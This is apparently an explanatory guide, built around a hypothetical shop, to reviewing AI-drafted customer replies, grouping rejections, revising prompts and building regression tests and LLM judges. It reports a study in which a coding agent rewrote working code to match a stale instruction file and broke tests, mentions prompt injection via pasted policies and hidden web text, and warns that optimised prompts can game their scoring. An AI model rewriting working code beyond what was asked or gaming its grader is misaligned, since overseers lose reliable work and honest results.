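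With one in five, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. With half, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The researchers asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no, averaged the answers, and then used the known images to correct for people's tendency to underestimate. In the groups that had seen few cancerous cells, this reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms, whereas pooling yes-or-no answers left misses at 28%. The method needs several people's answers for each case, so it suits a set of stored examples better than a queue of live replies.

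Epping and colleagues conclude that the known cases used to measure people should be separate from those used to train them. Seeded bad drafts for measuring catch rates should leave the overall share of bad drafts roughly unchanged, as one a day among 40 does. For practice, the shop could give reviewers ten short excerpts a week, half of them bad, with the answers straight afterwards. In Business Today, a KPMG partner similarly recommends libraries of cases with seeded errors for safe practice.

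Another remedy is for the reviewer to judge before seeing the AI's answer, which the results on tutoring indirectly support. When a customer writes about a return, she could read the message and the order and choose "refund", "exchange" or "neither" before the draft appears. The assistant would save no time if she wrote her own reply to every customer first. If a quarter of her 40 daily drafts concern returns and each choice takes a minute, the choices add ten minutes a day.

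Her first answer also makes automation bias measurable. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing a correct first answer after receiving wrong advice. If she and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. A reviewer who chose "exchange" and then accepted a draft promising a refund has either been swayed or stopped reading, so the software could ask her to look again.

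A warning beside a doubtful draft may also help. The trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* again gave physicians six cases, with errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Some of the 72 physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so either could explain the difference. In the shop, the other models would need the current returns policy, or they might show a green light beside a draft that makes a false promise.

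The evidence for shorter sessions is weaker. Free-text feedback got worse late in the half-hour experiment by Shahriari and colleagues, but that doesn't show how long a reviewer can read customer replies before she starts missing errors. The shop could check for a decline over the day by placing half its seeds in the morning and half in the afternoon. After ten weeks it would have about 125 of each, enough to detect a difference in miss rates of around eleven percentage points or more. If reviewers miss more in the afternoon, the shop could move the half hour of analysis to mid-afternoon.

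Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals, but they tested neither. Moving a reviewer from one AI system to another might not restore her attention. In their data, among people who reviewed several coding agents, approval rose by similar amounts for three of the four. Alternating between reading drafts and answering customers directly seems more promising, and it would also keep her knowledge fresh.

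A check for long runs of acceptances has to account for how many drafts are bad. If one in five is bad, the chance that 20 drafts in a row are all good is only about 1%. If one in twenty is bad, the chance is 36%, so a run of 20 acceptances means little.

Small payments are unlikely to help. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but this made no clear difference. The amount may have been too small, or people may already have been trying their best. The researchers also required some participants to supply the right figure whenever they marked one wrong. Those participants missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. The shop needs corrections, so the form should save the rejection with one click before the reviewer starts writing the correction.

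### Which drafts to read

So far the shop's reviewers have read every draft. If the shop grows to 3,000 replies a week and keeps the same five reviewers, who together can read 1,000, it will have to choose which drafts they read.

| Drafts that people read | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 | Reviewers have a chance to catch any error | The shop needs ten more reviewers |
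| A random 1,000 | Their rejection rate is a fair estimate for all drafts | About two-thirds of bad replies go out unread |
| The 1,000 the model is least sure of | Reviewers find more errors per hour, if the model's doubts are well placed | Reviewers miss errors that the model makes confidently |
| The 1,000 with the highest stakes | Reviewers can stop the costliest errors | The shop learns little about the rest |

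The share of a model's work that people must review depends heavily on how well its uncertainty matches its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company therefore can't estimate how many reviewers it needs from accuracy alone.

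Choosing outputs for review by the model's confidence can miss errors like the refund promise. If the assistant's instructions still contain last year's policy, nothing lowers the model's confidence when it follows them. Another risk arises when the model withholds its low-confidence answers, which is called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) found that this helped clinicians on balance but led them to miss more of the cases they were looking for.

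The shop's reviewers should first read every high-stakes draft (those about refunds, legal rights or safety), then the ones the model is unsure of. They should also read a random sample of the rest, because the shop can't judge how good the assistant is overall from flagged drafts alone.

Suppose the shop flags 600 of the 3,000 drafts for either reason, and reviewers reject 240 of them. The log shows a rejection rate of 40%, but nobody has read the other 2,400. If 2% of those are bad, the week has 288 bad drafts, or 9.6% of the total. If 20% are bad, it has 720, or 24%. The log would be the same in both cases. This is selection bias, where the way of choosing cases distorts what they seem to show.

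Now suppose reviewers also read a random 200 of the other 2,400 and reject ten, or 5%. Each group counts in proportion to its size:

overall rejection rate = (0.20 × 40%) + (0.80 × 5%) = 12%.

The sample is small, so the true figure could be from about 10% to 15%, and the estimate still needs correcting for errors that reviewers miss. But the shop can now rule out 24%. The two groups total 800 drafts, which leaves time for second readings and seeds.

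The random sample can also reveal errors that the shop didn't know to look for. If six of the ten rejected drafts give the number of the closed phone line, the shop can start flagging every draft that contains a phone number. The software should choose the sample, since a reviewer who picks her own drafts may avoid the long ones. It should also hide whether a draft was flagged or random, or reviewers may read the random ones less carefully. The shop should set the sample size in advance and keep to it in busy weeks. Because most random drafts are fine, reading them feels like a waste of time, and a manager will want to drop them first.

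### Radiology's change from scores to discussion

Once the shop has a catch rate for each reviewer, it could rank them, but many radiologists who tried scoring one another's work have moved away from it.

*Quality care and safety know no borders* describes RADPEER, an American College of Radiology programme that makes peer review part of ordinary work. A radiologist reading a new scan often looks at the patient's previous one too, and can score her agreement with the earlier interpretation from 1 to 4. The College collects the scores so that radiologists can compare themselves confidentially with their peers and see where they need to improve.

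This kind of scoring has worked poorly. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* reports that it led radiologists to under-report errors and that participants didn't find it valuable. It also very rarely identified radiologists who were performing badly, which was one of its main purposes. Radiologists had reason to under-report, since a low score could damage a colleague's record and that colleague might later score theirs.

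Many departments have therefore adopted peer learning, in which radiologists discuss errors as a group to improve, without grading whoever made them. *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* describes how one abdominal imaging department does this. The dictation software prompts radiologists to submit randomly chosen cases, and they can volunteer others. A committee of colleagues meets monthly to go through the cases that offer something to learn.

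Departments that made the change have seen more reports of errors, and radiologists consider the new system fairer and more useful. The increase probably means people are more willing to admit mistakes, but it doesn't show that radiologists make fewer of them. A hospital also still has to know if one of its radiologists is dangerous.

The shop has another reason not to rank its reviewers. Even if all five caught 70% of errors on average, the best and worst scores on 50 seeds each would typically differ by about 15 percentage points. A manager who rewarded the top reviewer and warned the bottom one would mostly be responding to luck.

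The shop should still measure individuals, but show each reviewer's results only to her and one person responsible for training. The manager would see the team's rate. Once a month, the reviewers could meet for an hour to discuss a few missed seeds and disputed drafts, with names removed. They might find that four of them missed the same error because the order screen hides the sale price until someone scrolls down, and the shop can fix the screen. If one reviewer's catch rate stays well below the others' over several months of seeds and practice, she shouldn't be the only person checking refund replies. The shop should explain that rule before it seeds the first error.

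## Finding error patterns and changing the instructions

Once the shop knows roughly how far it can trust its reviewers, it can use their rejections to change the assistant. Suppose they reject 150 drafts in one week. The maintainer can't investigate each one separately, but most are probably a few problems repeated, so she looks for error patterns, which are groups of rejections that share a description and, as far as anyone can tell, a cause.

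### From a week's log to a few groups

The log lists the criterion that each draft broke, but counting these won't show the causes, because two drafts can break the same criterion for different reasons. The maintainer should therefore open each record, compare the draft with the correction and with what the assistant was given, and write a short note about the first thing that went wrong.

She notes the first mistake because it often leads to others. Suppose a draft treats a sale coat as a full-price one, then promises a refund, explains how to post the coat back and says when the money will arrive. Fixing the first mistake would probably remove the other mistakes, so the note should read "treated sale item as full price". An unrelated mistake in the same draft needs its own note.

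After about 50 notes, she can sort them into named groups and carry on in batches of 25, adding a group whenever a note doesn't fit. She can stop when a batch adds no new group. Even if 25 randomly chosen rejections in a row fit the existing groups, though, the kinds she hasn't seen could make up as much as 11% or so of the total. After 50 in a row, the limit is about 6%. With only 150 records at two minutes each, she could read them all in five hours, but a company with 5,000 rejections a week would need the stopping rule.

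Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) made a similar check in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, which lists common faults in the files developers write to tell AI coding agents how a project works. They took six kinds of fault from 14 articles, then looked through the pull requests that had changed such files in 100 projects. Only 17 contained a relevant discussion, and only two of those were about problems with the files. Both problems fitted the list, but two cases are too few to show that it is complete.

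### Three groupings of the same pull requests

The groups also depend on who makes them. At least three research teams have sorted rejected pull requests from AIDev, a collection of more than 33,000 pull requests that AI coding agents submitted to popular GitHub projects, and they got quite different results.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests, 562 of which were still accessible, and derived its categories from the cases. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto et al., 2026) took 109 rejected requests from each of five agents and 109 from people, and started from an existing list of reasons. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covered only bug fixes. The table matches their categories as closely as possible. Percentages are of the agents'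 requests that each team could read.

| | Ehsani and colleagues | Nakashima and colleagues | Abujadallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected agent requests | 562 | 545 | 306 |
| No visible reason | 41%, labelled "abandoned/not reviewed" | 69%, labelled "unknown" | 49%, labelled "others" |
| Closed after inactivity | Included above | 8% | 17% |
| Duplicated or replaced by other work | 25% | 9% | 6% |
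| Failed tests or builds | 18% | No such category | 7% |
| Wrong, incomplete or badly designed code | 6% | 2% | 10% |

The teams classified requests closed without comment differently. Ehsani and colleagues assigned every request a reason for rejection and labeled these "reviewer abandonment", which they report as the most common cause. Nakashima and colleagues treated them as missing data. Both choices are defensible, but a maintainer may read a request, find it hopeless and close it without comment, so a missing comment doesn't show that the reviewer abandoned the request.

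The three teams also looked at different evidence. Nakashima and colleagues read the review discussion, while the other two teams also counted failed automated checks. If a request failed its tests and somebody closed it without comment, Nakashima and colleagues would have had to call the reason unknown.

The borrowed list probably made a difference too, because people who start with a list tend to notice what is on it. It came from *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), which examined 92 rejected requests from one agent and took five of its categories from research on refactoring, which means tidying code without changing what it does. The list has categories for obsolete, oversized and overcomplicated changes but none for a failed test. Nakashima and colleagues did add four categories for requests that didn't fit, such as those people had submitted only to try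 out an agent.

Finally, the samples differ. Abujadallah and colleagues left out OpenAI's Codex, which had submitted most of the requests in the collection, because they couldn't tell what it had contributed to each fix. One agent can also account for nearly all of a category. Devin automatically closes requests that have been inactive for a week, and inactivity explains 32% of its rejections in Nakashima and colleagues' sample, compared with at most 4% for any other agent. None of this really explains why Ehsani and colleagues found so many more duplicates, since both teams covered the same five agents and all kinds of work.

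These choices change the estimate of how often the agent's code was at fault. Among rejected requests with an identifiable reason, faulty code and failed tests account for about 40% in Ehsani and colleagues' data, 33% in Abujadallah and colleagues' and 7% in Nakashima and colleagues'. Peralta and colleagues' figure was 36%, but as a share of all rejections. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) reports that another team found functional failures dominated when it looked only at rejected requests with review comments. A company that used any one of these figures to decide whether to improve its agent or its review process could easily make the wrong choice.

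The shop has an advantage over these researchers because its reviewers record reasons as they work. It should still have two people group the same 50 rejections separately and compare the results. When two researchers did this in Ehsani and colleagues' study, their agreement was only 0.55 on the kappa scale. They discussed their differences, added a fourth main category for agents that ignored instructions or raised licensing problems, and coded 50 more. Agreement over all 100 was then 0.91, although they had already discussed half of those cases. Abujadallah and colleagues reached 0.605, and a third researcher had to settle 93 disagreements.

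### Ranking by frequency and harm

The shop's 150 rejections fall into five groups. Sixty drafts state a wrong refund rule, 30 have the wrong tone, 25 omit facts about the order, and 15 contain other mistakes by the assistant. The assistant wasn't at fault in the remaining 20, so the maintainer leaves them out of the ranking.

Frequency alone would put tone second. But a rejected draft never reaches a customer, so the harm comes from similar drafts that the reviewers missed. If they catch a share *c* of the drafts with a fault, then

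missed drafts ≈ rejected drafts × (1 − *c*) / *c*.

The team catches 70% of faulty drafts, so if it rejected 60 refund drafts, about 26 other faulty ones probably went out. The maintainer can multiply that number by the typical cost of one such reply. The costs below are invented. She has moved one draft out of the "other" group because it asked a customer to send card details by email.

| Fault | Rejected | Probably missed | Cost of one missed reply | Cost per week |
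|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund rule | 60 | 26 | $40 | $1,030 |
| Asks for card details | 1 | 0.4 | $2,000 | $860 |
| Omits order facts | 25 | 11 | $5 | $54 |
| Other assistant faults | 14 | 6 | $5 | $30 |
| Wrong tone | 30 | 13 | $2 | $26 |

The refund rule comes first either way, but a fault that appeared only once comes second and tone drops to last. The estimate for that fault is extremely rough, since one case could easily have been none or three, but the shop would be foolish to wait for more cases. The catch rate also varies by fault, and reviewers probably miss more wrong deadlines than rude greetings.

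The 30 tone rejections a week still use up five hours of reviewers' time, because a bad draft takes ten minutes longer to review than a good one. If the fix takes 15 minutes, the maintainer may as well make it the same afternoon.

### Choosing the remedy from the cause

Before responding to the 60 refund drafts with a firmer instruction, the maintainer should check the saved inputs, because the right fix depends on what information the assistant had.

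| Cause | What the records show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear policy | Reviewers' corrections contradict one another | The policy owner decides what the answer is |
| Missing data | The assistant never received the fact it needed | Supply the data |
| Bad instruction | The instructions are outdated, vague or contradictory | Edit them |
| Model limit | The assistant had the right rule and the right facts, and still fails on repeated runs | A program, a worked example, another model, training or a person |

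Of the 60 drafts, 38 promise refunds on sale items, and the instructions contain only last year's policy. Updating the instructions should fix most of these. Another 12 concern orders paid for partly with gift vouchers. Some reviewers changed the draft to refund the card and others to refund the voucher, because the policy doesn't cover the case. Changing the instructions won't help until the policy owner decides how to refund these orders. In the last ten, the assistant had the 30-day limit and the delivery date but miscounted the days. A few lines of code can calculate the last day for a return and add it to the prompt, which is safer than telling a language model to count more carefully.

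Of the 25 drafts that omit order facts, 19 were replies to customers who asked where their parcel was, and the software had never passed the courier's tracking status to the assistant. Adding the instruction "always tell the customer where the parcel is" could make these replies worse, because the model might invent a location. In the other six, the assistant had the status and left it out, so an instruction may help.

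The maintainer can check whether an error comes from a bad instruction or a limit of the model by putting the correct rule at the top of the prompt and running the same message ten times. If the assistant gets it right every time, the old instructions probably caused the error. If it still fails in four of the ten runs, more emphatic wording is unlikely to be enough.

Research on coding agents supports looking for the cause of an error before changing the instructions. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, read attempts that had failed only a few tests, where one extra piece of information seemed most likely to help. The agents had mostly lacked skill rather than knowledge. One built the whole requested feature but introduced a bug. Another retried after a login had expired, although the task called for renewing the login beforehand. Giving the agents the project's real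 instruction file turned none of these near misses into a success.

Abujadallah and colleagues recommend the opposite remedy. They suggest adding more guidance on approach and testing to the agents' instruction files, because developers rejected many fixes for taking the wrong approach or failing tests. They didn't test this, and Khatri's results suggest it would help only where the agent lacked information that a person could write down, such as "Sale items are exchange only."

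### Rules, examples and past corrections

If the instructions are at fault, the maintainer can change what the model reads in four main ways.

| Method | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Facts and policies that someone can state | May affect cases its writer didn't think of |
| Worked example | Tone and layout | The model may copy details that don't apply |
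| Retrieved corrections | Many different rare cases | Brings back outdated or one-off corrections |
| Automatic rewriting | Many past cases with reliable scores | Prompts grow long, and errors in the scores shape them |

For the 38 sale items, a rule is enough. The old instructions say "Customers can return any item for a full refund." The maintainer should replace that sentence, because adding an exception at the bottom would leave two conflicting rules. The new version could read: "Check whether each item was bought in a sale. For sale items, offer an exchange within 30 days, never a refund. For full-price items, offer a refund." It includes the full-price case so that the assistant doesn't start refusing every refund.

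Rules work less well for tone. "Be warm but not too cheerful" leaves a great deal to the model, so the shop should show what it means with a complaint and a good reply, taken from a real correction. It should also add a second example about another subject. If the only example is about a coat, the model may use wording suited to coats in replies about broken kettles.

Examples don't make up for a wrong instruction. *ESPO* (2026) compares several ways of improving prompts, all starting from a deliberately weak one that scored 31.1% on average over seven sets of tasks. Adding worked examples without changing the instruction gave 29.7%. The maintainer should correct the refund rule before she adds an example reply about refunds.

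Retrieval means looking up relevant text and adding it to the prompt. When a message arrives, a program searches the log for the three most similar past messages and adds the reviewers' corrections to the prompt. This suits rare cases, such as a customer who wants to exchange one shoe from a pair, because each correction takes up space in the prompt only when it may be needed. The note-writing tool mentioned earlier reuses support staff's edits similarly.

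PRELUDE, a 2024 research framework, had a language model infer a user's preference from each edit and store it as a short description. Before writing the next email or summary, the system looked up the descriptions from similar past cases. The tests also used a language model to simulate the user, so they don't show how well the method works for real people who change their minds.

Two of the shop's customers may write almost identical messages about the same coat, but different return rules can apply if only one of them bought it in the sale. The program should therefore match on the order as well as the message. When the returns policy changes, someone must remove the corrections that relied on the old one, or the assistant will keep learning from them.

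### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

A language model could propose the rules, so the shop wouldn't have to write each one by hand. One widely tested method for this is GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), from Agrawal and colleagues in 2025. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes an AI assistant with its own version of GEPA and outlines the parts, which would fit together in the shop roughly as follows.

1. The maintainer supplies the current instructions and, say, 60 past customer messages. Each comes with a way to score a reply and written feedback, such as a reviewer's correction.
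2. The program runs the assistant on a small batch of about five messages and saves everything it produced, including any intermediate steps.
3. A language model reads those records with the feedback, writes a critique of what went wrong, and revises the instructions accordingly.
4. The program tries the revised instructions on the small batch. If the replies are no better, it discards the revision, which saves the cost of a full test.
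5. If they are better, the program scores the new version on the larger set, message by message. It keeps every version that does best on at least some messages, even if another has a higher average.
6. It picks one of the surviving versions to revise next, or merges two, and repeats until the budget runs out. The maintainer gets the version with the best overall score.

"Pareto" refers to the fifth step. Suppose version A handles 50 of the 60 messages well and version B handles 42, but only B gets voucher orders right. A program that kept only the version with the best average would discard B, along with whatever made it work on voucher orders. GEPA keeps both, so a later version may combine them.

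According to *KISS Sorcar*, GEPA's developers reported gains of up to 20 percentage points over a reinforcement-learning method on six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. Both figures are best cases. For the shop, the reduction in runs matters more than the size of the gain, because it has hundreds of corrections and can't easily produce hundreds of thousands.

Later tests by other researchers are favourable but less dramatic. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Instructions improved by hand raised it by two points, which could easily have been chance. Part of GEPA's gain came from telling the model how to format its answers, such as using exact values instead of decimals, so that near misses counted as correct. GEPA was run only once, and another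 run might have produced a better or worse prompt.

In *ESPO*'s comparison, GEPA raised the average from 31.1% to 70.9%. The poor starting prompt made that easier, so a team that has maintained its instructions for a year shouldn't expect a similar gain. ESPO, a newer method with a step for diagnosing groups of errors, reached 74.7%, though its own developers ran the test. They also found that GEPA accumulated redundant rules. On one task, its prompt was 1.7 times as long as ESPO's and scored about six points lower. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) also found that GEPA's final prompts were about twice as long as the originals, because they had shifted from specifying what to do to explaining how to do it.

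Automatic rewriting makes sense when the shop has many scored cases and no obvious explanation for the failures. The refund failures have an obvious explanation, and a person can fix the rule in a few minutes. Unlike mathematics problems, few customer replies have a right answer to score against, so a careless scoring method could lead GEPA to instructions that raise the score more than they help the customer. A person should read the new instructions and delete anything the shop wouldn't have written on purpose.

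### Whether instruction files help coding agents

The best evidence on whether written instructions improve results comes from software development. A coding agent reads a project's instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. Developers often add to the file when an agent annoys them, much as the shop's maintainer would.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written an AGENTS.md file. The agents worked with the developers' file, a file generated by a language model, or no file. On average, they completed 2.4% more tasks with the developers' files than with no file, and 2% fewer with the generated files. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The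 generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

The agents did respond to the files. When a file mentioned a particular package-management tool, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains much of the cost. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that developers should include only what an agent couldn't find in the project itself, such as unusual conventions. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) says their study showed that instruction files generally reduced success, but that overstates the results in the study's current version.

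Khatri compared two agents with and without instruction files on up to 17 tasks and found no measurable effect on success either. The study was small, and Khatri estimated that reliably detecting a ten-point effect would take at least 120 tasks. One project's file seemed to save time. It included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, and with that warning Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner. Khatri found this by searching the data after the experiment, and it is based on only five tasks, so it is only suggestive.

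Other studies have mixed results. According to Khatri's summary, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found shorter run times and fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes and companies pay for), whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. Farrag cites research in which adding a file raised the share of accepted pull requests in some projects and lowered it in others. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 53.5% of 316 projects had a file in force, but having one explained very little of the variation between projects.

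This evidence is more encouraging for the shop than it first appears, because the experiments mostly measured whether code passed tests, which seldom depends on a local rule. The shop rejects drafts for breaking local rules, and the agents in the experiments did follow local rules when the file stated them. The maintainer has good reason to write down the exchange policy, but little reason to add a page about the shop's history and values.

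### How instructions go wrong

AI agents can follow an outdated instruction over better information. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small software projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, then added a feature to each project and followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

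Xu and Wu think this happens because the software presents the file as an instruction and the code as information from a tool. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't control the model. When the researchers added one sentence telling agents to follow the existing code if it disagreed with the documentation, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. But the file was always the outdated source in this experiment. If a team had just changed the file to abandon an old convention, the same sentence would make agents keep following that convention.

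The shop could have the same problem if the assistant looks up the current returns policy while its instructions still contain last year's. Deleting the old rule is the better fix, but a similar sentence could tell the assistant to follow the policy page and report the difference. That sentence should name the page, because a customer may paste in a refund policy of his own.

Contradictions can also appear when several people edit one file. Dos Santos and colleagues used a language model to check 100 files for conflicting instructions. It flagged 28, and human review confirmed 16. One file told agents to put new components in one folder and, further down, in another. A model could search the shop's instructions for contradictions every month, as long as someone checks what it finds.

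About four in five of the files with contradictions were also longer than 200 lines, the limit that Anthropic recommends. Of all 100 files, 42 were over the limit, and the longest had 1,477 lines. Anthropic warns in its documentation, which dos Santos and colleagues quote, that its model is less likely to follow longer files. The independent evidence for this is weaker than the advice implies. Gloaguen and colleagues found that length had no significant effect on success, but few of their files were very long, and a model can complete a task without obeying every rule. Keeping files short is still worthwhile because long ones cost more on every run and are harder for people to check.

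The maintainer can make room by moving rarely needed rules, such as those for returns from abroad, out of the standing text and having the software add them only when they apply. She should also remove rules that no longer do anything. If the software now works out the last day for a return, the paragraph about counting days can go. Noting the date and the rejections behind each rule helps whoever edits the instructions next year understand why it is there. Nobody had changed 24 of dos Santos and colleagues' files since creating them, although work on the projects had continued.

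Some rules fit only the complaint that prompted them. After the reply that advertised the spring collection to a widow, a manager might add "never mention the spring collection". That would block a useful answer to a customer who asks about spring coats, and it wouldn't stop the assistant from advertising the autumn collection to another widow. "Don't advertise anything to a customer who mentions a death, an illness or a complaint" addresses the mistake more directly. Before adding this rule, the maintainer should try it on a few messages where it ought to apply and a few where it shouldn't, then save those messages for the tests.

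Anthropic advises adding a rule when its model makes the same mistake a second time. That is a sensible default for small faults, since a single odd draft may never recur. The draft that asked for card details was serious enough to justify a rule after the first occurrence.

A group of rejections may also reflect one reviewer's taste. Suppose 13 of the shop's 30 tone rejections come from several reviewers and concern cheerful endings in replies to complaints, while the other 17 come from one reviewer who dislikes contractions such as "we'll". If the maintainer looks only at the total, she may tell the assistant to write formally, and the other four reviewers will start rejecting drafts for sounding cold. Counting each group by reviewer takes a minute and would show that the 17 come from one person. That person might still be the only one to notice a real fault, so the maintainer should give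 ten of the 17 drafts to two colleagues without telling them about the earlier verdicts. If they accept nearly all of them, the 17 rejections don't justify changing the instructions.

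## Turning rejections into tests and automated judges

Errors the shop has fixed can return, so it needs a regression set, a file of past failures that it reruns after every change. Zhang, Wang and Lei (*Catching One in Five*, 2026) studied their own company's assistant, which takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. After a round of fixes, they reviewed its conversations and recorded 14 more error patterns, several of which were old faults that had come back.

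### From a log entry to a test

The log entry for the sale coat already contains most of what a test needs. The maintainer copies the customer's message and the order as the assistant received them, and gives the test a fixed date. Without one, the right answer to a test about the 30-day limit on exchanges would be different a month later.

She then writes down that any passing reply must offer an exchange and must not promise or hint at a refund. She shouldn't require the reviewer's exact wording, because there are many good ways to say this.

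Next she removes private data by replacing names, addresses and order numbers with invented ones, using the same replacements in the message and the order. If she changes the dates, she keeps the same number of days between delivery and complaint. A program can find most email addresses, but a person should still read the message, because someone might recognise the customer who bought a suit for her husband's funeral even without her name.

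With only one case, the maintainer could "fix" the problem by adding a rule about coats. She therefore writes a few near variants.

| Variant | What a passing reply must do |
|---|---|
| Same message, but the coat was full price | Offer a refund |
| A kettle from the sale, in different words | Offer an exchange, no refund |
| A sale scarf and a full-price hat in one order | Offer an exchange for the scarf and a refund for the hat |
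| A sale coat delivered 31 days ago | Explain that the exchange period has ended |
| The customer pastes in a policy that promises refunds | Keep to the shop's own policy |

The full-price coat matters as much as the others, because an assistant that refuses every refund would pass the original test.

Each case also needs several runs. If the false promise still appears in one draft out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it. Ten runs have a 65% chance of catching it at least once, and thirty runs have a 96% chance. But running 100 cases ten times each produces 1,000 replies. Reading them at eight minutes each would take about 133 hours, so software has to do most of the marking.

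### Checks for code and checks for a judge

Ordinary code should do every check it can, since it costs little to run and gives the same answer each time. It can count words, look for the closed phone line's number, or compare the return deadline in a reply with the one it calculated. But searching for "refund" wouldn't reliably catch replies that wrongly offer one, because a correct reply may say "We can't refund sale items." For that check, the shop needs an automated judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's outputs against criteria.

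The maintainer could narrow the judge's job by having the assistant label each reply "refund", "exchange" or "neither" in a hidden field. Code would compare the label with the order, and the judge would only have to check that the reply matches the label.

A judge also needs the same information as a good reviewer. When Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering assistant, the judge did best on faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It did badly on faults that only show up when several turns are compared. For example, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the assistant to confirm the order anyway. Grading the reply requires a record of what the customer had already ordered. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge the contents of the cart before and after each message, though they hadn't tested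 this.

### Cases the prompt's editor doesn't see

People who edit the instructions will keep editing until the tests pass. If they can see every test case, they may end up with instructions that work for those cases and few others. A program that rewrites prompts automatically can produce the same result much faster.

The shop should therefore hold back some cases, say 40 out of 100, and have someone else run them. If an edited prompt passes 58 of the 60 visible cases (97%) but only 29 of the 40 hidden ones (73%), the edit has probably overfitted to the visible cases. The person running the hidden cases should report only how many failed in each error pattern. If the maintainer has to read a hidden case to understand a failure, that case moves to the visible group and a new one replaces it. All the variants of one rejection should stay in the same group, or the hidden cases will be near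 copies of the visible ones.

Old cases can become wrong. If the shop starts refunding sale items next January, the coat test will fail every correct reply, so someone must amend it on the day the policy changes. A case that has passed every run for a year, through two changes of model, is no longer informative and could move to a larger set that the shop runs once a month. Cases about law, safety or card details should stay in the main set however long they have been passing, because running them costs little compared with the harm a repeated failure would do. The shop should archive retired cases with a date and a reason, in case the policy changes back.

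### Building the judge

The shop can build its judge from drafts that reviewers have already graded. The software divides these drafts into three groups before anyone writes the judge's instructions.

| Group | Bad drafts | Acceptable drafts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 20 | 20 | Reading while writing the judge's instructions, and supplying examples for them |
| Tuning | 60 | 60 | Comparing versions of the judge |
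| Testing | 100 | 400 | Measuring the version chosen |

The judge's instructions should contain one narrow question per criterion, such as "Does this reply promise or suggest a refund that the policy doesn't give?" Code can then combine the answers using the rubric's rules. Asking which of two replies is better is riskier, because model judges often failed to choose the reply with the error repaired. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a practitioner's guide, also favors yes-or-no verdicts. These let a team count how many bad outputs the judge catches and how many good ones it wrongly rejects.

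The maintainer runs each version on the tuning group, reads the mistakes and revises, much as EvalGen did automatically. The best version's score on the tuning group will be too high, because luck helps decide which version comes first. If ten versions each truly catch 80% of bad drafts and make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will typically score around 88% on the group's 60 bad drafts. The shop needs the testing group to measure how good the chosen version is.

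The labels in the testing group have to be more reliable than those in the ordinary log, so two people should check each draft. As with the seeded errors, some of the bad drafts should come from customer complaints. Even one extra reading of 500 drafts takes about 67 hours, or more than five weeks of the team's analysis time. A team that can't spare that time could start with 100 drafts of each kind and accept a less precise result.

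Suppose the judge rejects 80 of the 100 bad drafts and 12 of the 400 acceptable ones. Its catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%, and its false rejection rate is 3%, with an interval of about 2% to 5%.

Somebody also has to check that a rejection by the judge has an effect. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the approval software flagged none of 100 conversations, though people confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the approval software did not use the judge's scores. It blocked a conversation only if the assistant failed to respond or broke a fixed rule. The judge's rubric also had only three categories, so it filed 113 of the 114 notes about confirming orders or the contents of the cart under "brand voice". The shop's judge should have an "other" category, as its reviewers do, and the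 maintainer should give it a few obviously bad drafts to see whether they stop a release.

### Why 91% agreement can be a bad result

Companies often report the percentage of outputs on which an automated judge agrees with people. When most outputs are good, a judge can score well by accepting nearly everything.

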